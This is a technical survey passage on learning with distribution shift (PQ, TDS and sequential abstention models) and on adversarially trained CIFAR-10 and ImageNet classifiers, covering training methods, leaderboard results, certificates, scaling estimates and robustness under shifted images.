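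PQ learning can also be harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, which output 1 if certain bits all have required values, are easy to learn when P = Q. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which output 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Whether an efficient DNF learner exists has been an open problem since Valiant's 1984 paper. The reduction works because each conjunction in the formula has no false positives, and at least one of the s conjunctions covers at least 1/s of the positive examples. A reliable learner can find a rule about as good as that one, and boosting combines such rules into an accurate classifier.

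### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) look for faster algorithms by having the learner accept or reject the whole test sample instead of abstaining on individual inputs. In their model, TDS learning, a learner that accepts outputs a classifier that answers every input, and this classifier must have error at most ε on Q. The learner must accept if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q. Each of these two requirements may fail with probability at most δ. The learner may reject if P and Q differ at all, even if the difference is harmless.

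An efficient PQ learner gives an efficient TDS learner, which can reject the test sample whenever the PQ learner would abstain on too much of it. Klivans and colleagues also found direct algorithms for several classes. None of these restricts Q, but all of them restrict P. Here n is the number of input dimensions:

| Class | Inputs under P | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | log-concave, standardized | agnostic | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
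| All halfspaces | standard Gaussian | realizable | n^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | standard Gaussian or uniform bits | agnostic | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | agnostic | n^O(log(s/ε)) |

Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. "Uniform bits" means every string of n bits is equally likely. Photographs and medical scans satisfy none of these assumptions. In the agnostic case, the guaranteed error is ε plus a constant times λ, where λ is the best joint error from the domain-adaptation bound. No learner can avoid a term of order λ.

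The simplest case is a halfspace through the origin in two dimensions. Suppose some halfspace classifies every input correctly, and the training data determine the direction of its boundary to within 1 degree on either side. The possible halfspaces then differ only inside two wedges, which together cover 4 of 360 degrees, or 1.1% of a Gaussian P. The learner counts the test inputs in the wedges. If only 1% fall there, the error on Q is at most about 1%, however much Q differs from P elsewhere. If 30% fall there, the learner rejects.

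For most of the other classes, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates. The learner rejects if any low-order moment of the test sample differs too much from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and outputs the polynomial's sign. This works if the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close together under P. The squared gap between them is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small under Q.

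Some classes are much harder to learn in this model than in ordinary learning. For convex sets with a Gaussian P, ordinary learning takes about 2^√n time for fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, but any TDS learner needs time exponential in n.

### The two models are equivalent when P is arbitrary

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that, if P can be any distribution, an efficient learner that can only accept or reject a whole test set can always be turned into an efficient learner that decides input by input. This is surprising because rejecting a whole test set gives much less information than deciding on each input.

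The PQ learner runs the TDS learner on samples from P and Q. If the TDS learner accepts, the resulting classifier can label every input without abstaining. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q, since it would have accepted a second sample from P. Replacing the inputs of that second sample one by one with inputs from Q lowers the probability of acceptance from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With 1,000 inputs, at least one replacement must lower it by about 0.001. That replacement gives a test for whether a single input came from P or Q that is slightly more accurate than chance.

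The rest of the proof strengthens this weak test by splitting the input space into regions until each is of one of three kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts when it runs on the region alone. The PQ learner uses the resulting classifier there.
- The region is far more likely under Q than under P. The PQ learner abstains.
- The region is far more likely under P than under Q. Any answer will do, because few test inputs fall there.

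Standard boosting would reweight the inputs instead of splitting them. If the TDS learner then accepted, its classifier would be accurate only on the reweighted version of Q.

The equivalence implies that, for arbitrary P, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. Klivans and colleagues conclude that efficient algorithms need assumptions about P even for such simple classes. The reduction doesn't apply directly to a fixed P such as a Gaussian, because a Gaussian restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian. They also found that a learner can efficiently PQ-learn halfspaces for every P and Q if it can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

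### A better benchmark when no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, the usual guarantees are weak even without a shift. Let opt be the lowest error on P of any classifier in H. If a learner finds a classifier with error close to opt on P, the domain-adaptation bound limits its error on Q to about opt + λ + div(P, Q). When P = Q and opt is 5%, λ is 10% and the divergence is zero, so the bound is 15%, three times the best possible error.

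Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the term opt by giving the learner a different goal. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is the largest value, over all f in H, of

Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − err_P(f).

If the shift multiaccuracy error is small, h is close on Q to every classifier that does well on P. The learner can estimate this error without labels from Q. Comparing h with the member of H that has the lowest joint error shows that err_Q(h) is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ.

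A classifier with the lowest training error may not do well by this measure. Suppose P = Q and H contains only f₁ and f₂, each wrong on a different 5% of inputs. They disagree on 10%, so choosing f₁ gives a multiaccuracy error of 10% − 5% = 5%. A classifier that picks one of the two at random for each input disagrees with each on 5%, so its multiaccuracy error is zero.

In general, a learner can find a classifier with low multiaccuracy error on P, and its error on Q is then at most λ + div(P, Q) + ε. In the example with opt = 5% and no shift, the bound falls from 15% to 10%, but it still depends on the unknown λ. With the new goal, TDS learning is also at least as hard as ordinary agnostic learning. For halfspaces and a Gaussian P, Stavropoulos obtains a lower bound of n^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of statistical query algorithms, which use estimated averages rather than individual examples.

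### Injected inputs in a sequence

PQ and TDS learners need a batch of test inputs in advance. In a sequential model from 2023, inputs arrive one at a time. Each is either a clean draw from P or an arbitrary input injected by an adversary, and the learner isn't told which. It predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. One member of H labels every input, including the injected ones. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean.

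Without abstention, an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner of thresholds, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the learner can abstain, knows P, and tracks the interval that may still contain the true threshold. When an input falls in this interval, the learner predicts the label consistent with the more probable part, so each mistake at least halves the interval's probability. After 20 mistakes, that probability is below one in a million. From then on, the learner abstains on inputs in the interval and makes no more mistakes. Over a million rounds, it can expect less than one abstention on a clean input.

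*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every class of finite VC dimension d. A learner that knows P makes on the order of d log T mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is 480 mistakes.

Not knowing P makes the problem much harder. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension when P is unknown and the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Both kinds of error grow roughly as T^(3/4). In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off against such adversaries. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can limit its mistakes to order T^α and its clean abstentions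 to order dT^(1−α), and no learner can do better on both for every class. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each, or roughly 3,200 for d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants. Against adversaries who react to the learner, the known guarantees cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies PQ learning to sequences of actions. The learner has recordings of an expert in two environments, but those from the second show only the situations the expert met, not the actions it took. The learner follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, as long as the total cost of a sequence stays bounded.

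### Compared with a fixed perturbation set

Robust learning and the two abstention models differ in what they need to know and what they guarantee:

| | Robust learning | PQ learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen before seeing Q | the perturbation set U(x) | nothing | nothing, but efficient algorithms assume a particular kind of P |
| Data from Q | none | unlabelled inputs | unlabelled inputs |
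| Assumption about labels | a perturbed input keeps its original label | the same member of H is right on P and Q | the same as for PQ learning, in the realizable case |
| Inputs answered | all | possibly none from Q | all or none |
| Low error on | every Q that stays within U(x) | any Q, counting only the answers | any Q that the learner accepts |

If a scanner makes every image 5/255 brighter, robust learning gives a more useful guarantee than PQ learning because it classifies every scan. If some scans are upside down, robust learning for small pixel changes guarantees nothing about them, while a PQ learner either abstains on them or answers with few mistakes.

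A PQ learner can cover k known test distributions by mixing their inputs into one test sample, but its tolerance must then be ε/(k + 1). At the √(d/m) rate, this takes about (k + 1)² times as much data. If the hospital later replaces its scanner, the learner needs a new sample of scans before its guarantee applies again.

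## Adversarially trained image classifiers set against the bounds

Few of the theorems so far cover the neural networks that people use to classify images. Researchers usually measure the robustness of those networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The standard adversary can change every brightness value by at most 8/255. An ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of the clean test images, but none after an attacker has altered them. The best adversarially trained network still correctly labels about 74% under known attacks.

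### Adversarial training step by step

The goal is to find network weights that minimize the average, over training images, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. Training approximates that highest loss with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this procedure:

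1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images and add a random permitted change to each.
2. For every brightness value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to the limit. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

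A brightness value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and ten steps of 2 are enough to cross that range. In step 4, Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions. The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

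PGD can miss the worst change, so the loss that adversarial training minimizes is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. With a weak attack, the difference between the two losses can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained with a single attack step instead of ten. With changes of up to 8/255, the basic one-step method gave 84.89% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under a strong attack. With changes of up to 4/255, it still gave 61.58% under attack. RERM can't fail in this way, because it checks every permitted change.

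### The standings

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every attack tried. These are some of its entries for changes of 8/255:

| Year and training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
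|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018, adversarial | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019, adversarial | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021, adversarial | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023, adversarial | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024, adversarial | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network, shown in the last row. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% for the 2019 network, before stronger attacks lowered the figure.

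The measured robust accuracy of other networks has fallen much further. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. Another defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%, and several networks that were published as robust now score below 2%.

A June 2026 result shows why the choice of attack matters. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image, smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, and then pass it to an adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.32%, above the leader's 73.71% but below the 75.28% that MeanSparse first scored. But random noise makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, and a version of AutoAttack that averages over many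 noise draws reduced the figure to 73.00%, slightly below the leader's score. Training took only about 35% as much computation as the leader's.

### What more scale would add

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. With N parameters and D images, the loss under attack is

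A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. For one of the better image generators, the most efficient way to use ten times more computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset about 2.7 times larger.

Bartoldson's formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading network needed. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier results and found a gain of about 4.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training computation. If that continued, 90% would take only about 10^25 operations. The estimates differ so much because Bartoldson's curve flattens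 as it approaches the limit. Both extrapolate far beyond the available data, so the amount of computation needed is uncertain, but even the lower estimate is thousands of times what the leading network used.

The 90% limit seems to come partly from the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and people got about 10% of them wrong because the altered image no longer fitted its original label. A change of 8/255 per pixel is usually harmless, but an attack on a robust network searches for the exceptions. If no classifier can avoid these errors, the problem is agnostic, and the realizable guarantees don't apply even to a perfect learner.

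For other kinds of attack, model size may matter more than data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on larger photographs, using visible masks, inserted objects and other attacks that don't limit how much each pixel can change. The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. The larger models had usually trained on more images, so these trends don't separate the effect of model size from that of data. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger collections.

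### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that adversarial training can go on for too long. Robust loss on the training images keeps falling, but robust error on the test images starts to rise. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike in the collapse under one-step training, where the attack is too weak, the network does become more robust on its training images.

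One explanation is that 50,000 images are too few. Schmidt and colleagues used Gaussian clusters to show that a sample can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but much too small for robustness, and the leaderboard is consistent with this. One 2024 method reached 57.09% without extra images and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, even though the second network was smaller. The training runs may have differed in other ways, but the gain suggests that data was a major constraint.

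The hidden-mistake construction suggests another explanation, which is that a network can correctly classify every permitted change to its training images and still make mistakes near other images. The two explanations are compatible, since extra data would help in either case.

A simple remedy is to measure robust error on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network that does best. In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues largely avoid repetition by generating enough images to use each one only once, so the network has little opportunity to memorize individual examples. They also average the weights over many training steps, which smooths out late fluctuations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) also trained the classifier to match the image generator's internal representations, which consistently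 improved results on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

Synthetic images come from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, not from P. A PAC bound that counts 300 million of them as independent draws from P would therefore be invalid, even if they help in practice.

### Why the VC bounds are vacuous here

A common network for CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, has about 36 million parameters. If its VC dimension d is roughly equal to that number, then with m = 50,000 training images

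d/m = 36,000,000/50,000 = 720.

The realizable bound on robust error is a constant times d/m, so it is of order 72,000%. The agnostic bound allows an excess error of order √720, or about 2,700%. Error can't exceed 100%, so neither bound limits the error. This calculation understates both bounds, because it leaves out the network's depth, which the standard bound on d multiplies by the number of parameters, and treats the problem as having two classes instead of ten.

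A better estimate of d wouldn't help much. Large networks can often fit any labels on their whole training set, in which case d is at least 50,000 and d/m is at least 1. The leading network was trained on 300 million synthetic images but has more than 300 million parameters, so its ratio is above 1 even if we count those images.

The ordinary VC bound is just as vacuous for a network with 5% error on clean images, so the problem is not specific to adversarial robustness. Both bounds have to hold for the hardest possible distribution, and photographs are evidently much easier to learn.

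Other bounds depend on the particular network that training finds. A compression bound, for example, is useful if a short file can describe the network. There are at most 2^b networks with descriptions of b bits, so the finite-class argument applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true robust error of every such network exceeds its robust training error by at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

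For m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, limiting this difference to 10 percentage points requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Allowing a difference of 50 points raises the limit to about 4.5 kilobytes. Storing each of the 36 million parameters as a single bit would take 4.5 megabytes, a thousand times as much.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the file with a probability distribution over networks. The learner chooses one distribution before seeing the data and another afterwards, and the bound grows with the difference between them. To keep the gap within 10 points on 50,000 images, this difference must again be no more than about 1,400 bits. For robust error, both methods also need the worst-case training error. If PGD misses some mistakes, using its estimate instead can make the bound false.

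### Attacks and certificates

If an attack fools a network on 26% of test images, the network's robust error on the test set is at least 26%. It may be higher, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe. A certificate does, by proving that no permitted change to the image alters the network's output, so certificates give an upper bound on robust error.

Checking a network exactly is NP-complete for common designs with ReLU activations, so practical certificates usually use cheaper, cautious methods. One is to limit how fast the outputs can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. If the top class leads the next by a margin M, then no change of Euclidean length up to

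M/(√2 L)

alters the predicted class. Brau and colleagues explain how to build networks with L = 1, for example by using weight matrices that preserve lengths. In an ordinary network, the easiest bound on L is the product of the layers' constants, which can be huge. With 28 layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5, it is about 85,000. A margin of 10 then certifies a distance of only 0.00008.

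A Euclidean certificate must reach the corners of the permitted cube to cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the corners are at distance (8/255)√3072, or about 1.74, so the margin must be at least 2.46 even with L = 1. Attention layers in transformers have infinite L unless the designer changes them, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

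Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the majority label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, the output stays the same for every change to the image of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier that assigns the label to a halfspace, because its boundary lies at exactly this distance from the image.

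With σ = 0.5, certifying a distance of 1.74 requires 99.975% of the noisy copies to agree, which is demanding because the noise in each colour value is typically half the brightness range. Less noise makes the image easier to classify but reduces the distance that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the certified distance is only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can evaluate every possible noise draw.

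A certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that a network labels correctly *and* has a certificate for. RobustBench gives such a figure for one of its entries at 8/255, a small network from 2020 designed for verification:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
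| Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | none given |
| Five-layer network from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

For the small network, the true robust accuracy on the test set must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%, so the attack missed very little. For the leader, the attacks show only that it is at most 73.71%. The leader is probably much more robust than the small network, since the two scores are about forty points apart and years of attacks on similar networks have usually lowered scores by only a few points. But this is a judgement from experience, and the sharp falls elsewhere on the leaderboard are a reason for caution.

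### A guarantee from 10,000 held-out images

A test set also supports a guarantee about future images from P. Suppose that n held-out images are independent draws from P and played no part in choosing the network. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of correct and certified images in the test set differs from its true value under P by at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

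For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.36 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or the training method.

With 95% confidence, the small network from 2020 therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 30.9% under P, and a robust error of at most 69.1%. This guarantee is weak but valid, even though the network's VC bound may well be vacuous. Applying the same formula to the leader's attack results gives only a lower bound of 24.9% on the leader's robust error under P. Testing the leader on a million more images would make that lower bound more precise but would not provide an upper bound.

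If the certificates come from randomized smoothing, each may be wrong with some small probability, and the bound has to allow for this. Reusing the test images also weakens the bound. If designers had fixed all 99 networks in RobustBench's table in advance, the margin would have to grow to about 2.0 points to hold for all of them at once. But researchers have used earlier results on the same test images to design new networks, which this correction doesn't cover. A fresh test set would avoid the problem.

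The guarantee covers only P and the shifts that the certificates allow for. If every test image drawn from P is changed by at most 8/255 per pixel and keeps its label, the small network's error is still at most 69.1%, because robust error is the worst ordinary error over all distributions that such changes can produce. Shifts to blurred photographs, or to photographs from a different source, generally fall outside this set. Attack results don't guarantee even this much, since a shift could move images to points the network misclassifies but the attack failed to find.

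A held-out test evaluates one finished network, whereas a PAC theorem gives in advance the amount of data a learner needs. We can use 10,000 certified test images to establish that a network is good enough, but not to work out how to train a better one.

### Do the perceived classes fill too much of the space?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason for the low robust accuracies. Most of the images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence look nothing like cats. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the full set of these "cat" images extends in so many directions that almost every image is close to it, so a small change to a picture of a ship is enough to make the network label it "cat".

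To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels until the network is confident. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)²/(λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the D principal directions. If the variance is the same in k directions and zero in all others, the ratio is k. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072:

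| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Confident images of one class, most robust networks | about 250 |
| Confident images of one class, ordinary network | about 3,060 |

In a simplified model where the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from low values to 3,072. Across 18 real networks, higher robust accuracy was also associated with lower dimension and a larger distance between random noise and the class. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer, but most other samples looked like noise.

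The correlation is striking, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the fragility, because the sampling method may account for part of it. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the samples keep most of that variation if a class is only a short distance away. A high participation ratio is therefore partly another sign that the distance is small.

High dimension is also compatible with robustness. In the example of two Gaussian clusters, the ideal classifier assigns half of the input space to each class, and its robust error is practically zero. That error depends on how far the boundary is from the inputs that P produces. Salvatore and colleagues report that distance from random noise is a good proxy for distance from real photographs in their networks, so the pattern may well be informative for image classifiers. But lower dimension is not a general requirement for robustness,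 and their results don't replace a bound on robust error.

### Bagging adversarially trained networks

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote of adversarially trained networks could reduce robust overfitting. RobustBench includes a few ensembles, but the two near the top instead mix a robust network with a more accurate, less robust one to better balance clean and robust accuracy. One of them reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack.

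The proposed vote could fail for two reasons. Each network would train on about half of the images, which may reduce robustness by more than the vote restores. The networks might also make the same mistakes, in which case one perturbation could fool most of them.

A fair test would attack the whole vote at once and compare it with a single network given the same total computation. Training the networks in parallel saves time but not computation, and classifying an image still requires running every network. With d/m at 720, the bagging theorems wouldn't predict the outcome.

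## 706 robust models tested on shifted images

The scores on RobustBench come from test images of the same kind as the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how much of that robustness remains when either the images or the attack change. They took 187 networks from RobustBench and other publications and trained another 519 themselves. Nearly all of the 706 belong to three groups, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns give the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points:

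| Training data | Changes allowed in training | Networks | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 56 | 27 | 22 |

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 23 image shifts. Fifteen are the corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, such as noise and fog, each at five strengths. The other eight are new image collections, four for each training dataset. Of the four for CIFAR-10, two repeat the original collection process with new photographs, one contains shrunken ImageNet photographs, and one, CIFAR10-R, contains artistic renditions. The ImageNet collections include ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints.

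The attacker can change each shifted image as much as in training, so a CIFAR-10 image may have fog added and then be perturbed by up to 8/255 per pixel. Li and colleagues average robust accuracy over the 75 corrupted test sets and, separately, over the four new collections, then take the mean of the two averages. Each new collection therefore makes up 12.5% of the score, and each type of corruption 3.3%.

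The six unseen attacks use the original test images. For a network trained against changes of 8/255, one attack raises the limit to 12/255, and another allows any change of Euclidean length up to 0.5, enough to move a single brightness value by half its range. The other four don't limit pixel changes this way. One shifts colours, one warps the image, and two search among images that a neural network rates as similar to the original. The score is the unweighted average over all six.

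### What the networks lose

The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2023 results had a robust accuracy of 70.8% on the original test images. This fell to 44.5% on shifted images and 35.8% under unseen attacks. Newer networks have passed it on RobustBench, but its drops in accuracy are typical of strong networks. Its group lost an average of 38 points on CIFAR10-R, 32 with altered contrast and 30 in fog.

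Networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length lost the most under unseen attacks. One of those attacks can change every pixel by up to 8/255, for a total length of up to 1.74, over three times the limit used in training. That probably explains part of the loss.

A network's average score on shifted images can hide a severe failure. A network that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2022 lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average network, and did almost as badly under two other kinds of noise. Its extra losses under noise total 98 points, but because of the weighting they lower its score on shifted images by only about 3. Three other networks trained with the same method didn't have the problem. Li and colleagues saw similar collapses in every network they tested that used either of two data augmentation schemes, and they don't know the cause.

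The training method strongly affects robustness to unseen attacks. Two CIFAR-10 networks had nearly the same robust accuracy on the original task, 53.5% and 53.8%, but under unseen attacks their accuracies were 27.9% and 46.2%. The second network uses hypersphere embedding, which makes its output depend on the directions of its internal vectors, not their lengths. It ranked 70th under the usual attack and third overall when the ranking included shifts.

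### A straight line between old and new scores

A network's robust accuracy R on the original images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted ones surprisingly well. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes of 8/255, Li and colleagues fitted these lines, in percentage points:

new collections: 0.64R − 6.3, corruptions: 0.79R − 4.2.

The two lines explain 99% and 98% of the variation between networks. For the best network, with R = 70.8, they predict 39% and 52%, which average just over 45%. The measured average was 44.5%.

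Both slopes are below 1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on the original images bring only six to eight more on shifted ones, and the most robust networks lose the most accuracy under shift. If the lines continued to R = 100, average robust accuracy on shifted images would be only 66%. At R = 90, where Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off, it would be 59%. For ImageNet, it would be 43% at R = 100. These figures are extrapolations, because no network in the study came near these values of R.

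Most improvements in training raise a network's robust accuracy on shifted images by little more than the linear trend predicts from its robust accuracy on the original images. In one comparison, adding synthetic images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted ones. The trend accounts for all but about 0.4 of the 6.9 points gained on shifted images.

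This regularity doesn't simply follow from the similar one for ordinary accuracy, because networks often lose accuracy when they gain robustness. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary accuracy on the original images didn't predict robust accuracy on shifted images.

The lines fit less well for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast, and the fit for these shifts gets worse as Li and colleagues remove weaker networks from the sample. They had trained most of the weaker networks themselves with a few standard methods, while the published networks use more varied methods. The line is therefore least reliable for the strong networks that people would most want to use. The relation is close for unseen attacks that limit pixel changes by size or length. In the main CIFAR-10 group, it is nearly absent for warping and for one of the two attacks based on perceived similarity.

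Li and colleagues found a related pattern that can be checked without labels from the test distribution Q. They measured how often two robust networks agree on attacked images, before and after a shift. These agreement rates also lie close to a line, which explained 99% of the variation for one new collection of images and 95% for one kind of noise. If robust accuracy follows the same line, unlabelled images are enough to estimate that line.

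### Shifted error below robust error

The best CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary error of 24.0% on shifted images, below its robust error of 29.2% on the original ones. If every shift had changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the ordinary error would be guaranteed not to exceed the robust error, which is the worst error over all such shifts. But the result doesn't confirm the guarantee, because heavy fog changes many pixels by far more than 8/255 and nobody has shown that the new image collections lie within that distance of CIFAR-10. The 24.0% is also an average, so the error on some individual shifts may exceed 29.2%.

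Other networks show that the comparison is a weak test. CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, had an error of 16.5% on shifted images and a robust error of 99% on the original images, so it easily satisfies the inequality despite having almost no adversarial robustness. The best ImageNet network violates the inequality, with an ordinary error of 54.2% on shifted images and a measured robust error of 40.2%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because artistic renditions and new viewpoints differ from the original photographs by much more than 4/255 per pixel.

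Robustness to attacks provably helps against one common change, random noise. According to the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the more robust a classifier is to the smallest harmful perturbation, the more robust it is to random noise.

### Robustness in unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained each network on several kinds of images and tested it on a kind it had never seen. One of their datasets, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network might train on the first three and then face sketches. These are the robust accuracies for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel:

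| Dataset | Kinds seen in training | Unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, four styles of picture | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome, everyday objects in four styles | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita, wild animals at different camera sites | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from different hospitals | 83.3% | 61.0% |

On four of the datasets, the networks kept between 65% and 80% of their robust accuracy in unseen domains, which supports Alhamoud and colleagues' conclusion that robustness carries over. They kept almost none on TerraIncognita, where their ordinary accuracy at the unseen camera site was also low, at 27.5%, compared with 44.1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy in the unseen domain on the other datasets too, though only from 93.6% to 91.4% for the unseen hospital.

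Training with the TRADES loss gave higher robust accuracy on both familiar and unseen domains, which fits the pattern Li and colleagues found.

Certified robustness also transferred to unseen domains. With randomized smoothing, the average certified distance fell by about 6% in the unseen domain on PACS, and by about four times as much at the unseen hospital. Visual similarity predicted these losses poorly. By a standard measure, photographs were the least similar to the other three styles in PACS, yet for some transformations the certified range was larger on unseen photographs than on the training styles.

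### Ordinary accuracy under natural shifts

The comparison with a line comes from earlier work on ordinary accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks. Accuracy on the original test set almost completely determined accuracy on a new set collected in the same way. They therefore defined effective robustness as a network's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that the line for ordinary networks predicts. If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on the original images usually reach 68% on the shifted ones, a network that scores 80% on the original images and 71% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of 3 points.

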